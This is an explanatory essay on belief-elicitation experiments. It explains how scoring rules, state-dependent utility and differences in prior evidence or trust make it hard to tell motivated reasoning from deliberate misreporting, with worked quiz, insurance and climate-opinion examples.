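# Telling motivated reasoning apart from rational misreporting in belief experiments

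## What a belief experiment measures, and why a self-serving answer has several explanations

In belief experiments, economists, psychologists and political scientists ask people how likely something is, or how large some quantity is, and usually pay more for answers closer to the truth. The questions range from exam performance to unemployment figures and election results. People's answers often lean in a direction that suits them. For instance, they rate their own ability too high or describe the economy in a way that favours their party. Researchers commonly attribute this to motivated reasoning, which means forming a belief that departs from the evidence towards what one would like to be true. They may be right, but an experiment records only what people say, and different states of mind can produce the same answer.

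Suppose a woman takes a quiz with a large group and then says there is a 60% chance that she scored in the top half. Everything the experimenter knows about her supports 50%.

She either scored in the top half or did not, and economists call each possibility a state. Her belief is the probability she actually assigns to being in the top half, and her report is the number she gives the experimenter. Healy (2026) defines belief in terms of choice in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides on experimental economics. She has a belief of 60% if she values a prize that she wins for being in the top half the same as a known 60% chance of winning that prize. This definition makes beliefs measurable, but it works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both states.

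### Where the 50% comes from

The benchmark is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Before she hears anything, the woman's chance is 50%, since half the group must be in the top half. Now suppose the experimenter sends her a message, "top half" or "bottom half", which is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 people like her, 50 belong to the top half, and 30 of those get the message "top half". Another 20 people get it by mistake. So 30 of the 50 people who hear "top half" really are there, and her belief should rise to 60%. In the notation of Drobner (2025), in *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence*, with q for the reliability of the message and γ for the belief she starts from, the new belief after good news is

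qγ / [qγ + (1 − q)(1 − γ)] = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

She then receives a second message, "bottom half", which is as reliable as the first and independent of it. Starting from 60%, Bayes' rule gives (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 50%, so the two messages cancel. If she had accepted the good message and ignored the bad one, her belief would still be 60%. Economists call it optimistic updating when good news moves a belief more than equally strong bad news does.

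### How experimenters pay for a probability

A flat fee gives people no financial reason to think hard or answer honestly, so experimenters use scoring rules, which are formulas that set the payment according to the report and what turns out to be true. The most obvious formula rewards exaggeration. If the woman earns ten cents for every percentage point she placed on the true state, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting 100% for the top half whenever she thinks it even slightly more likely than not.

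The quadratic rule fixes this by making the penalty grow with the square of the error. With $10 at stake, a report of 60% earns $8.40 if she is in the top half and $6.40 if she is not, while a report of 50% earns $7.50 either way. If she believes 50%, reporting 60% earns her $7.40 on average, ten cents less than reporting 50%. Someone who cares only about average earnings therefore does best by reporting her true belief. A cautious person will move her report toward 50%, where the payment is certain.

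Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, removed that difficulty by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report of 60% gives the woman an 84% chance of the prize if she is in the top half and a 64% chance if she is not. Because there are only two possible outcomes, cautious people and people who like risk should both prefer a higher chance of winning. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, used a version that participants can follow without a formula. The computer draws two random numbers from 0 to 100. If the woman is in the top half, she wins when her report equals or exceeds at least one of them. If she is not, she wins when her report is below at least one of them.

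Burdea and Woon also tested a form of matching probabilities, a method for finding the known chance of a prize that a person considers as good as a bet on the event. The computer draws a single number. If it is higher than her report, she gets a lottery with that percentage chance of the prize. Otherwise, she wins the prize if she scored in the top half. If she overstates her belief, she can end up with the bet on herself when the lottery would have given her a better chance. For example, if she believes 50%, reports 60% and the computer draws 57, she gives up a 57% chance of the prize for a 50% one.

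Economists call rules like these incentive compatible, meaning that people do best by reporting their true beliefs, under certain assumptions about what they value. But the incentive can be very weak. When the true belief is 50%, reporting 60% lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point under the binarized rule and by half a point under matching probabilities. Burdea and Woon's bonus was 40 cents, so this exaggeration would have cost a participant less than half a cent on average.

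Payment rules can also confuse people. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that telling participants about the binarized rule's incentives made their reports less truthful. Healy ran similar tests but could not reproduce this result, and found hardly any deliberate manipulation in the chat logs of participants who answered in pairs. The disputed misreports shift toward the middle of the scale, so they don't explain a move from 50% to 60% well.

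### Four ways to arrive at 60%

The woman's answer has at least four explanations.

1. She wanted to have done well, gave the bad message too little weight, and now believes 60%. This is motivated reasoning.
2. She believes 50% and knowingly says 60%, because saying it brings her something worth more than the accuracy payment she gives up. This is rational misreporting.
3. She believes 50%, but the prize would mean more to her if she had scored well, and under the payment rule 60% is then her best answer. The mistake is the analyst's, who has assumed the wrong thing about what she values (utility mis-specification).
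4. She believes 60% and has good grounds to. Perhaps the quiz leaned on subjects she knows. A hint as informative as one of the experimenter's messages is enough to take her from 50% to 60% by Bayes' rule, and the experimenter never counted it.

Mixtures are possible too. She might believe 55% and say 60%.

In both the deliberate misstatement and the misjudged payment rule, her belief is exactly what the evidence supports. The two cases differ in the source of the benefit. When she deliberately misstates her belief, she benefits from the report itself, because she looks clever to the experimenter or enjoys saying the number. She gets that benefit whichever half she turns out to be in.

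She may also misreport because the prize is worth more to her in one state than in the other. As with the misjudged payment rule, she gets nothing from the reported number itself. Suppose she has promised her friends a dinner if she did well, and the prize would pay for it, so winning is worth one and a half times as much to her in the top half as in the bottom half. If she believes she has a 50% chance of being in the top half, her best report under the binarized rule is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60%. Matching probabilities gives the same figure. Economists call this state-dependent utility. It can also lower reports, since someone with the same belief who would want the prize as consolation for a bad score should report less than 50%. Theorists have long known that choices among bets cannot by themselves rule it out.

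*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021) groups self-image, partisan cheering and state-dependent money together, since each gives the person a stake in how things turn out. Experimenters do better to separate them, because they respond to different changes in the experiment. If the experimenter switches to a flat fee, the participant's payment no longer depends on the state, so the dinner gives her no reason to say 60%. Any pleasure she takes in saying it remains, and saying it no longer costs her money.

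### Why anyone would hold a distorted belief

The standard psychological account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which separates the goal of being accurate from directional goals, the wish to reach one particular conclusion. People with a directional goal, she argues, still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search memory for support and do not notice that what they find is a biased sample. In one experiment she describes, participants led to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behaviour. But in a related study, extraverts given that message still rated themselves well above introverts on extraversion, so the effect had limits. On this account, the quiz-taker can talk herself up to 60% by recalling the questions she found easy, but probably not to 95% if she left half the sheet blank.

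Kunda was answering critics who, in the 1970s, had explained the same findings without any motive. They argued that a person who has usually done well may sensibly expect to do well again, which is an earlier version of the uncounted-evidence explanation. Her best reply came from experiments in which people shift their attitudes to justify something they have just done. A tranquillizer that suppressed their bodily arousal also stopped the shift, which is hard to explain as unmotivated inference from prior beliefs. She also considered misreporting, since people might list flattering memories just to look good, but she thought response speeds were harder to fake. Together, these results are decent evidence that motives can distort judgment, but they concern attitudes and self-descriptions and cannot show that a motive lies behind any particular answer of 60%.

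Kunda also left open the possibility that the wish only makes people ask themselves "Did I do well?", and that they then look for confirming examples out of ordinary habit. If so, the experimenter's question, "How likely is it that you scored in the top half?", could start the same search in someone who does not care about the answer, which makes the boundary less clear.

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, analyse motivated reasoning by treating beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. A rosy belief feels good, as self-esteem and hope do, and it can be useful, because a confident person perseveres for longer and convinces others more easily. The harm comes later, when the person acts on the belief. The quiz-taker may enjoy feeling clever for a month and then pay to enter a competition she was never likely to win. Bénabou and Tirole expect more distortion where being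 wrong does the individual little harm, with political opinions the usual example. Deliberate misstatement should also be more common when an inaccurate answer loses the person little money, so a gap that shrinks when the stakes rise is consistent with both explanations.

Bénabou and Tirole describe people maintaining such beliefs by avoiding unwelcome information, failing to absorb it, and doing things that will later serve as proof of their own qualities. Memory also helps. In one study they cite, by Chew, Huang and Xiaojian, participants looked at intelligence-test questions and tried, for pay, to recall how they had answered them two months before. When asked about questions they had never seen, 56% "remembered" answering correctly and 9% incorrectly. This looks like sincere self-flattery, but these answers are also reports, which may differ from what participants believed.

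The evidence on updating is weaker than Bénabou and Tirole suggested when they wrote that people typically absorb good news and discount bad. Of nine economic experiments that Drobner tabulates, two found optimistic updating, five found no asymmetry, and two found that participants gave more weight to bad news. Effects can also be small. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao 2026), participants judged which of two urns the computer had selected, using the colour of a drawn ball and two competing models of how many balls of each colour the urns held. In some rounds one urn paid more, which moved reports toward that urn by 1.7 percentage points on average. The shift was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% of participants whom Qiao classified as relying on whichever model fitted the ball best, and 0.5 points among the majority, who averaged the two models. A ten-point gap is large by comparison,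 so an experimenter who finds one has reason to consider the other explanations before attributing all of it to wishful thinking.

### Self-deception and lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) describes self-deception, broadly, as acquiring and keeping a belief despite strong contrary evidence because of desires or emotions that favour it. Philosophers disagree about whether people do this intentionally. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard definition of lying as saying something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. A self-deceived quiz-taker therefore reports the number they believe, while a lying one reports a different number.

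According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so even a true statement can be a lie. Likewise, if the woman believes 50% but says 60%, she has misreported even if she turns out to be in the top half. Rational misreporting also covers more than lying, since someone who types 60% into an anonymous form because it feels nice may not intend to deceive anyone.

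People's conduct can help somewhat in distinguishing motivated belief from deliberate misreporting. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, imagines a business owner who is at some level aware of the signs that her firm will fail, but insists that business is improving and takes out a loan on that basis. Someone who was only pretending to be confident would presumably not borrow. The philosopher Lynch likewise treats a willingness to take risks on an assumption as a mark of real belief, but acknowledges that others think self-deceivers know the truth all along. Participants paid under a scoring rule take a small risk of this kind when they report a belief, but a penalty of half a cent is a weak test of whether they hold it.

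### What depends on the answer

Most people report that they drive better than average. Tsakas points out that the reason should matter to an insurer. Drivers who really overrate themselves may take more risks, while drivers who are only boasting won't necessarily do so. Others may be right by their own definition of good driving. A slow, careful driver and a quick, skilful one can each reasonably claim to be better than most. Kunda cites work by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg showing that people see themselves as above average mainly on traits open to several definitions, and less so when the researcher supplies the definition. A safety campaign aimed at overconfidence would have little effect on drivers who are boasting or on those who are right by their own definition.

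The explanation matters more in politics, where Democrats and Republicans give very different answers about charged events, such as who will win the next election. If they believe what they report, Tsakas argues, the division could set off extreme political reactions, which bears on whether governments should regulate misinformation. If both sides are exaggerating to support their party, the real gap is smaller than it appears in surveys, and correcting beliefs that people do not hold will achieve little. They may also have heard different things from sources they have some reason to trust. In that case the disagreement is real but can be explained without wishful thinking, and they need better information.

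## Why a paid answer alone does not reveal a belief

A payment rule can lead people to report their beliefs only if the experimenter knows what the payment is worth to them. Economists usually assume that a dollar has the same value to a participant whatever the facts turn out to be. When that assumption fails, people with different beliefs can give the same answers, and offering them more bets will not show which belief each person holds. Theorists call this the identification problem.

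### Two beliefs, one set of choices

In the quiz example, let m be the woman's belief that she scored in the top half. A bet pays her x₁ dollars if she did and x₀ dollars if she did not. Let u₁(x) be the value she places on x dollars if she is in the top half, and u₀(x) the value she places on them if she is in the bottom half. The standard theory assumes that she maximizes expected utility, which means that she weights the value of each payment by its probability and prefers the bet with the highest total. She therefore judges a bet by

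m·u₁(x₁) + (1 − m)·u₀(x₀).

Now pick any other belief, k, between 0 and 1, and adjust the utilities to compensate. Multiply u₁ by m/k and u₀ by (1 − m)/(1 − k). Someone with belief k and these new utilities judges the same bet by

k·(m/k)·u₁(x₁) + (1 − k)·[(1 − m)/(1 − k)]·u₀(x₀).

The k's cancel, leaving the original expression, so the two people rank every possible bet in the same order. Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that an analyst who had seen the woman choose between every pair of bets still could not tell which belief was hers.

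Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top half, and a dollar is worth 1.5 to her if she is and 1 if she isn't. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.75 for the top half and 0.5 for the bottom half. Someone who believes 60% and values a dollar at 1.25 either way gets the same products. Bets depend only on these products, so the two people bet the same way. Infinitely many other combinations of belief and value would lead to the same bets. If money paid in some state affects a person's choices, she must think that state possible. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that her bets alone reveal nothing more about her beliefs.

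### What people report under a quadratic rule

The same problem appears in a single paid report. Let a dollar be worth g₁ in the top half and g₀ in the bottom half. For a report r, the quadratic rule pays a − b(1 − r)² dollars if the woman is in the top half and a − br² dollars if she is not. The number b sets how much errors cost her, and in the earlier $10 example a and b are both 10. Her expected utility is

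m·g₁·[a − b(1 − r)²] + (1 − m)·g₀·[a − br²].

Raising r a little improves her payment in the top half and reduces it in the bottom half. At her best report the gain and the loss balance, so

m·g₁·(1 − r) = (1 − m)·g₀·r,

which rearranges to

r/(1 − r) = [m/(1 − m)]·(g₁/g₀).

The odds she reports are the odds she believes, multiplied by how much more a dollar is worth to her in the top half. She reports her belief only if g₁ and g₀ are equal. The formula no longer contains the stakes, b, so paying more for accuracy does not change this bias.

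Changing the payment rule does not help either. With binarized rules and matching probabilities, the participant also chooses from a menu of bets, and Tsakas shows that these methods require the same assumption. In them, g₁ and g₀ stand for the value of the fixed prize in each state.

Deliberate misstatement works differently, because the benefit comes from the report itself. Suppose a dollar is worth the same in both states, and that reporting a higher number gives the woman a benefit worth n dollars per unit of report, where one unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100%. She now maximizes

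m·[a − b(1 − r)²] + (1 − m)·[a − br²] + n·r.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives 2b(m − r) + n = 0, and therefore

r = m + n/(2b),

up to a ceiling of 100%. This bias adds a fixed number of percentage points to the belief, and it does depend on the stakes. The constant benefit is a simplification. Taken literally, it implies that anyone with the slightest taste for a flattering answer would say 100% for a flat fee. Real people must have other reasons for restraint, such as disliking a lie or not wanting to look ridiculous.

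### Three people who report 60%

Three quiz-takers, Ann, Beth and Clara, face the $10 quadratic rule, and all of them report 60%.

Ann believes the probability is 60%. Money is worth the same to her whichever half she is in, and she gets nothing from the number she reports beyond the payment, so she reports 60%.

Beth believes she has a 50% chance of being in the top half, which is odds of 1. She has promised the dinner from the earlier example, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her if she is in the top half. She therefore reports odds of 1.5, or 60%.

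Clara also believes 50%, but she likes giving a high number. Her n/b is 0.2, so n is $2, or two cents for every percentage point. Moving from 50% to 60% gives her 20 cents' worth of pleasure and lowers her expected payment by 10 cents. Beyond 60%, each further point would lower her expected payment by more than the pleasure is worth, so she reports 60%.

An experimenter might hope to tell the three women apart by giving them new evidence. Suppose each woman then receives one of the messages from the earlier example, which are right 60% of the time, updates by Bayes' rule, and reports again.

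| | Belief before the message | First report | Report after "top half" | Report after "bottom half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| Beth | 50% | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| Clara | 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

Ann and Beth will give the same report however many messages they receive. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the strength of the evidence, and Beth's dinner multiplies them by 1.5, so the result is the same in either order. Clara always adds ten points, so her reports differ more from theirs near the ends of the scale, but at these values the gap is a single point, which no experimenter could detect among ordinary human error.

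This problem is less serious for studies of updating. Beth's reported odds are wrong, but they change by exactly the right proportion after each message. If the relative worth of money across states stays the same throughout, state-dependent utility can make her look overconfident, but it cannot make her look as if she favours good news over bad.

Real participants may combine these motives. With g₀ set to 1, the general formula is

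r = [m·g₁ + n/(2b)] / [m·g₁ + 1 − m].

Someone who believes 45%, values a dollar 1.5 times as much in the top half as in the bottom half, and has an n/b of 0.12 will also report exactly 60%. The experimenter sees only the report and cannot work out the belief, the relative value of a dollar and n/b from it.

In principle, Clara is easier to detect than Beth. The proof about rescaled utilities assumes that people care only about how much money they get in each state, but Clara also cares about reporting a flattering number. If the experimenter replaced the probability question with choices between bets, she would have no such number to report and would choose like someone who believes 50%, unless she also enjoys betting on herself. Beth would still choose exactly as Ann does.

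### Wanting a thing to be true

None of this means that anyone who hopes for a good score will misreport. Suppose being in the top half gives the woman a joy worth w, on top of whatever money she receives, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Her expected utility is then

m·w + m·[a − b(1 − r)²] + (1 − m)·[a − br²].

The term m·w does not depend on the report r, because she gets the joy only if she did well, whatever she types. Her best report is therefore still m, even if w is worth a thousand times the prize. Tsakas makes the general point that adding a constant to utility in one state leaves the inferred belief unchanged. Economists who study auctions and similar mechanisms often assume that money enters utility separately in this way, which lets them use ordinary scoring rules on people with a strong interest in the answer.

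Wanting an outcome distorts a person's report when the outcome changes what money is worth to her. Beth's dinner does this because the money and the good result go together. An election might do the same. Tsakas suggests that a partisan whose candidate loses may move abroad, where her money buys less. A dollar is then worth more to her after a victory, so she will overstate her candidate's chances. Tsakas also suggests that she may feel miserable and spend to console herself. In that case a dollar is worth more after a defeat, so she will understate her candidate's chances. So partisans' concern for the result does not by itself explain why their reports lean towards their own side. The critic also has to explain why winning would make money more valuable to them.

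A financial stake can create the problem even when the pleasure of winning does not. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) examines such cases for lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if an event happens, and its price is supposed to reveal the expert's probability. If utility is linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same however rich the expert is, all three methods recover the true belief. If utility is not linear but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, while scoring rules and promissory notes work only approximately, when the payments are very small. If utility is not linear and the expert does have another stake, all three can fail.

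Suppose everyone in the top half wins a scholarship, so the woman will have $225 if she did well and $100 if she did not. Let her utility be the square root of her money. An extra dollar then adds about 0.033 in the top half and 0.05 in the bottom half, so g₁/g₀ is two-thirds. If she believes 50%, she will report 40%, however small the payment for accuracy. If vanity has raised her belief to 60%, she will report 50% and look unbiased. A hidden stake can therefore mask motivated reasoning as well as produce reports that look like it.

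Kadane and colleagues found especially extreme results in a market at equilibrium, and a simple case suggests why. If a claim that pays a dollar when a certain candidate wins sells for 40 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 60% buys claims until she no longer wants more. By then, a win would leave her so much richer than a loss would that an extra dollar is worth less than half as much to her after a win as after a loss. She therefore values a small new bet on the candidate at 40 cents on the dollar, and under a scoring rule she reports 40%. A trader who believes the chance is 20% and has sold as many claims as he wants also reports 40%, so both reports match the market price and reveal neither trader's belief.

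Kadane and Winkler's result for linear utility does not conflict with Beth's case, because they consider a single utility function for total wealth, with stakes that make the expert richer or poorer. Beth's utility rises in a straight line in each half, but the two lines have different slopes.

### The paralysed husband and the letter to Savage

Tsakas uses an example to show how much a report can differ from the belief behind it. A man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. An insurer offers his wife a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. She is indifferent between buying it and not.

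If her husband recovers, the policy leaves her $10,000 worse off, and if he does not, it leaves her $90,000 better off. She is indifferent between having the policy and not having it, so an analyst who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks recovery is nine times as likely as continued paralysis, a belief of 90%. But she loves her husband, and money would mean far more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, supposes that she privately puts his chances at only 10%. She would still be indifferent if a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. Under a quadratic rule she would report odds of 1/9 × 81, or 9 to 1, which is again 90%, so she would appear to be thinking wishfully even though she is pessimistic about his recovery.

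A factor of 81 is enormous, and the example proves only that such a gap is possible. An experimenter can use the formula to calculate the factor needed in a given study. If someone's evidence supports 50%, a dollar must be worth 1.5 times as much to her in the favoured state to explain a report of 60%, three times as much to explain 75%, and nine times as much to explain 90%. It is hard to see why a few dollars would be worth three times as much to someone because she did well on a quiz. Such a difference is easier to imagine with a serious illness or a large investment. State-dependent utility is therefore a weak explanation for large distortions in low-stakes laboratory tasks, though it could account for small ones.

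In 1954, Leonard Savage founded the modern theory of subjective probability by deriving people's probabilities from their choices among bets. The objection to this method goes back to Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as an appendix to one of his essays. In Aumann's counterexample, Mr Smith's wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His bets on the operation depend both on how likely he thinks it is to succeed and on how much he would value money as a widower.

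Savage admitted the problem was serious and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also proposed describing the outcomes more fully, so that Mr Smith would choose among outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" instead of plain sums of money. Baccelli objects that this introduces bets nobody could offer, including one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The proposal also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance find it sensible to suppose that money has a different value to the sick and the healthy.

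Baccelli imagines several versions of Mr Smith, some of whom would reveal themselves through their bets. One becomes more cautious about money if his wife dies. He thinks the operation has an even chance of success. Yet for a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives than bet on her death. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death. The size of the prize should not affect which event he thinks is likelier, so an experimenter who varied it would notice that something was wrong. Another Mr Smith would renounce the world and prefer less money to more, which also produces visibly odd bets.

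Other versions leave no such clue. If Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much without his wife, his choices are consistent, but under a quadratic rule he reports a 67% chance of success when he believes it is 50%. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he reports 100%. Checking that people rank events the same way for small and large prizes is worthwhile, but participants who pass may still be reporting something other than their beliefs.

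Baccelli gives a political example similar to that of the husband for whom nothing would matter. A local expert believes a certain candidate will win an election and regards that result as an irreversible disaster, after which no amount of money would interest her. Under a scoring rule, her best answer is therefore that the candidate has no chance. An experimenter would take her for a partisan who refuses to face defeat, even though she expects it.

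### How far the impossibility goes

Tsakas cites Kadane and Winkler, along with Karni and Safra's *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1995), for the claim that a scoring rule cannot identify a belief without further assumptions about utility. The word "impossibility" can mislead, however, because researchers can change the assumptions or collect other kinds of data.

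Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, looked for a way to derive probabilities and utilities together. They added the preferences people would have if they were given the probabilities of the states. A later theorem by Karni and Schmeidler goes further and uses people's rankings of hypothetical lotteries over combinations of states and money. Beth, for example, might compare two imaginary coin tosses. One gives her either "top half and $10" or "bottom half and nothing". The other gives her either "top half and nothing" or "bottom half and $10". Her chance of being in the top half is 50% in both, whatever she believes about the actual quiz, and any separate joy at doing well counts equally in both. If she prefers the toss that pays in the top half, money must be worth more to her there. With enough answers of this kind, the experimenter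 could work out the factor of 1.5 and divide it out of her report.

The drawback is that Beth cannot actually make such a choice, because nobody can give her a place in the top half, just as nobody can let Mr Smith choose whether his wife survives. Baccelli argues that any complete solution will have to use preferences of this kind, which go beyond choices, at least where the person cannot influence the event. He also notes that the weaker 1983 version, which holds the probabilities fixed while people compare options, does not identify a unique belief. An experimenter who takes this approach replaces an assumption about utility with trust in unpaid answers to strange questions, and someone like Clara could distort those answers too.

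Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, later designed an experiment that elicits beliefs when utility depends on the state. According to Tsakas, the method assumes that the utility people can get in each state is limited, and it approaches the true belief only as the payments grow without bound. A researcher would therefore need a very large budget or hypothetical payments. Tsakas's own remedies, which add a second uncertain event or one further choice, cost much less but need their own assumptions.

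### Whether there is an "actual belief" to find

So far we have described Beth as having a belief of 50% that her choices fail to reveal. Some theorists would reject that description. On the classical view, preferences are the only thing anyone can observe, and a belief is only the probability in the formula that describes those preferences. Assuming that money is worth the same in every state is then a convention for choosing one formula out of many, like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. Tsakas reports the accompanying argument that if every version of the formula predicts the same bets, there is no reason to care which one matches something in the person's head.

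The argument is sound for anyone who only wants to predict bets. An insurer who wants to know whether the paralysed man's wife will buy a policy can treat her belief as 90% and predict her choice correctly. Healy's definition of belief would likewise give Beth 60% without its condition that the prize be worth the same in both states.

People often want beliefs for other reasons, though. In Baccelli's version of the story, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. Learning how he would bet would not help her if his bets mostly reflect how little he would care for money without her. Tsakas gives the similar case of an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices to inform her own decisions, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house.

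Tsakas therefore treats the actual belief as something real that nobody can observe directly, though he concedes that his mathematics would work equally well on the classical view. Baccelli more cautiously assumes that beliefs are worth identifying for their own sake, and argues that economics needs them anyway, since many of its results depend on what people believe or on whether they share the same beliefs. He also says that treating money as equally valuable in every state is partly a "metaphysical commitment of sorts", because no choice could show it to be wrong.

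Research on motivated reasoning has to take a position on whether a belief is more than a description of someone's bets. Saying that a person's wishes have distorted her belief implies that she has a belief and that it differs from what the evidence supports. If her belief is just the probability that best describes her bets under the usual convention, then Ann and Beth both believe 60%. If the evidence supports 50%, both count as biased, even though Beth has weighed the evidence correctly and merely promised her friends a dinner.

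## Working out what an unbiased reasoner would conclude

In the quiz example, the woman's starting benchmark was 50% because half the group must be in the top half. That figure suits someone who knows nothing about her own ability. Real participants know something about theirs, so a researcher who compares every report with 50% may find bias where there is none.

### How most people can rationally think they are above the median

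Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that people are not necessarily overconfident when most of them rate themselves above average. Psychologists and economists have often treated such ratings as proof of overconfidence, since only half of people can be above the median. In an earlier version of the paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), Benoît and Dubra give the example of a population of drivers. A third are highly skilled and never cause accidents, a third have medium skill and a 40% chance of causing an accident in a given period, and a third have low skill and an 80% chance. The drivers all know these figures but not their own skill level.

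Out of 300 such drivers, 180 get through the first period without causing an accident: all 100 of the highly skilled, 60 of medium skill and 20 of low skill. A driver with a clean record therefore has a 56% chance (100 in 180) of being in the top third. So 60% of the population can conclude, without any error in reasoning, that they are probably better than the median driver.

Larger majorities are possible too. Suppose everyone in the top half and 60% of the bottom half answer an easy quiz question correctly. Out of 100 people, 80 get it right, and 50 of those are in the top half. If they know they got it right and know how others did, all 80 should report a 62.5% chance of being in the top half. If only 40% of the top half and nobody in the bottom half can answer a hard question, 80 people get it wrong, and by the same reasoning they should report 37.5%. In surveys, most people likewise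 rank themselves above average on simple tasks and below average on difficult ones. Benoît and Dubra prove that any majority short of the whole population can rationally rate itself above the median, so counting the people who do so doesn't show that anyone is biased.

### What data would still show overconfidence

In both quiz examples, the reports average 50% across the whole group because people who did badly on the question lower their estimates. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) derive three tests from this fact.

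- If everyone reports their probability of being in the top half, the reports should average 50%.
- Suppose a share x of the group claims a probability of at least q of being in the top fraction y. Those people alone add at least q·x to an average that must equal y, so q·x cannot exceed y. For example, at most 60% of people can rationally believe they have an even chance of being in the top 30%.
- If the researcher also knows the results, at least a fraction q of the people making that claim should turn out to be right.

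These limits change how to interpret Svenson's survey, in which 46% of American drivers placed themselves in the top 20% for skill. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, up to 40% could rationally have said so, which reduces the excess from 26 percentage points to six. Among Swedish drivers, 66% placed themselves among the safest 40%, well within the limit of 80%.

However, it is unclear what Svenson's drivers meant. Someone who sees a 45% chance that her IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115 is probably above the average of 100, but her expected IQ is 97. She could reasonably place herself on either side of the average. Benoît and Dubra show that if people rank themselves by expected ability, any pattern of rankings is consistent with rationality. An experimenter should therefore ask for a probability or offer a bet.

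In Benoît and colleagues' first experiment, 129 people recruited at Carnegie Mellon University saw sample questions from an easy quiz, then chose between betting on their own score and taking a lottery for the same $10 prize. When the choice was between betting that they would score in the top half and taking a 50% lottery, 74% bet on themselves, which is consistent with rationality. The other two choices were more demanding.

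| Choice | Bet on themselves | Most who rationally could | Bettors who succeeded | Fewest who rationally should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, or a 60% lottery | 64.3% | 83.3% | 54.9% | 60% |
| Top 30%, or a 50% lottery | 51.9% | 60% | 32.8% | 50% |

The number of people betting on themselves was never too high for a rational group. But too few of those who bet on reaching the top 30% got there, and a rational group would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The shortfall among those who turned down the 60% lottery could easily be due to chance.

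In the second experiment, 74 students used matching probabilities to report how likely they thought they were to reach the top half. Their average report was 67.2%, far above 50%. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly were well calibrated, predicting 71% on average and succeeding 71% of the time. Those who had answered three or four correctly predicted almost the same, 68% or 69%, but only about 40% of them succeeded.

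This is good evidence of a mistake but not of wishful thinking. The tests rely on people knowing how the rest of the group is likely to do. A student who got four practice questions right may not have realized that over 40% of the others got all five. In the first experiment, Benoît and colleagues also told some participants that the quiz was an intelligence test and described the advantages of intelligence. That should have strengthened any wish to do well, but it had no effect on how they bet.

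### When people trust sources differently

The unbiased benchmark also depends on how much each person trusts the source of the evidence. Suppose three readers each think there is a 50% chance that human activity is the main cause of climate change, and then read a report by scientists concluding that it is. A reader who believes such reports are right with probability s should multiply her odds by s/(1 − s). If the first reader's s is 90%, her belief should rise to 90%. If the second's is 55%, hers should rise only to 55%. If the third thinks these scientists are wrong more often than right, with s at 40%, her belief should fall to 40%. All three started with the same belief and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they now disagree.

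*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes an observational equivalence problem, in which two different processes would produce the same data. It discusses an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman in which a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have had little faith in climate scientists to begin with.

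People whose beliefs move in the opposite direction from the evidence may still be reasoning well. Druckman and McGrath describe a study by Zhou in which three of eight messages urging government action on climate change reduced Republicans' support for such action. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests can sensibly conclude the opposite of what the speaker recommends. Druckman and McGrath argue that studies of climate opinion have seldom distinguished motivated reasoning from differences in trust, but they do not claim that motivated reasoning is rare. A more trusted messenger should help change minds if the problem is trust, but may not if people are protecting a conclusion.

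One proposed criterion is that an accuracy-seeking reader judges new evidence independently of what she already believes about the question, while a motivated reader calls it weak because it contradicts her. This criterion is too strict when people are unsure about the source, because the evidence then sometimes supports putting more trust in sources that agree with them. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a fact, and a stranger who is equally likely to always tell the truth or always lie tells her the opposite. By Bayes' rule, she should be 90% sure that the stranger is a liar.

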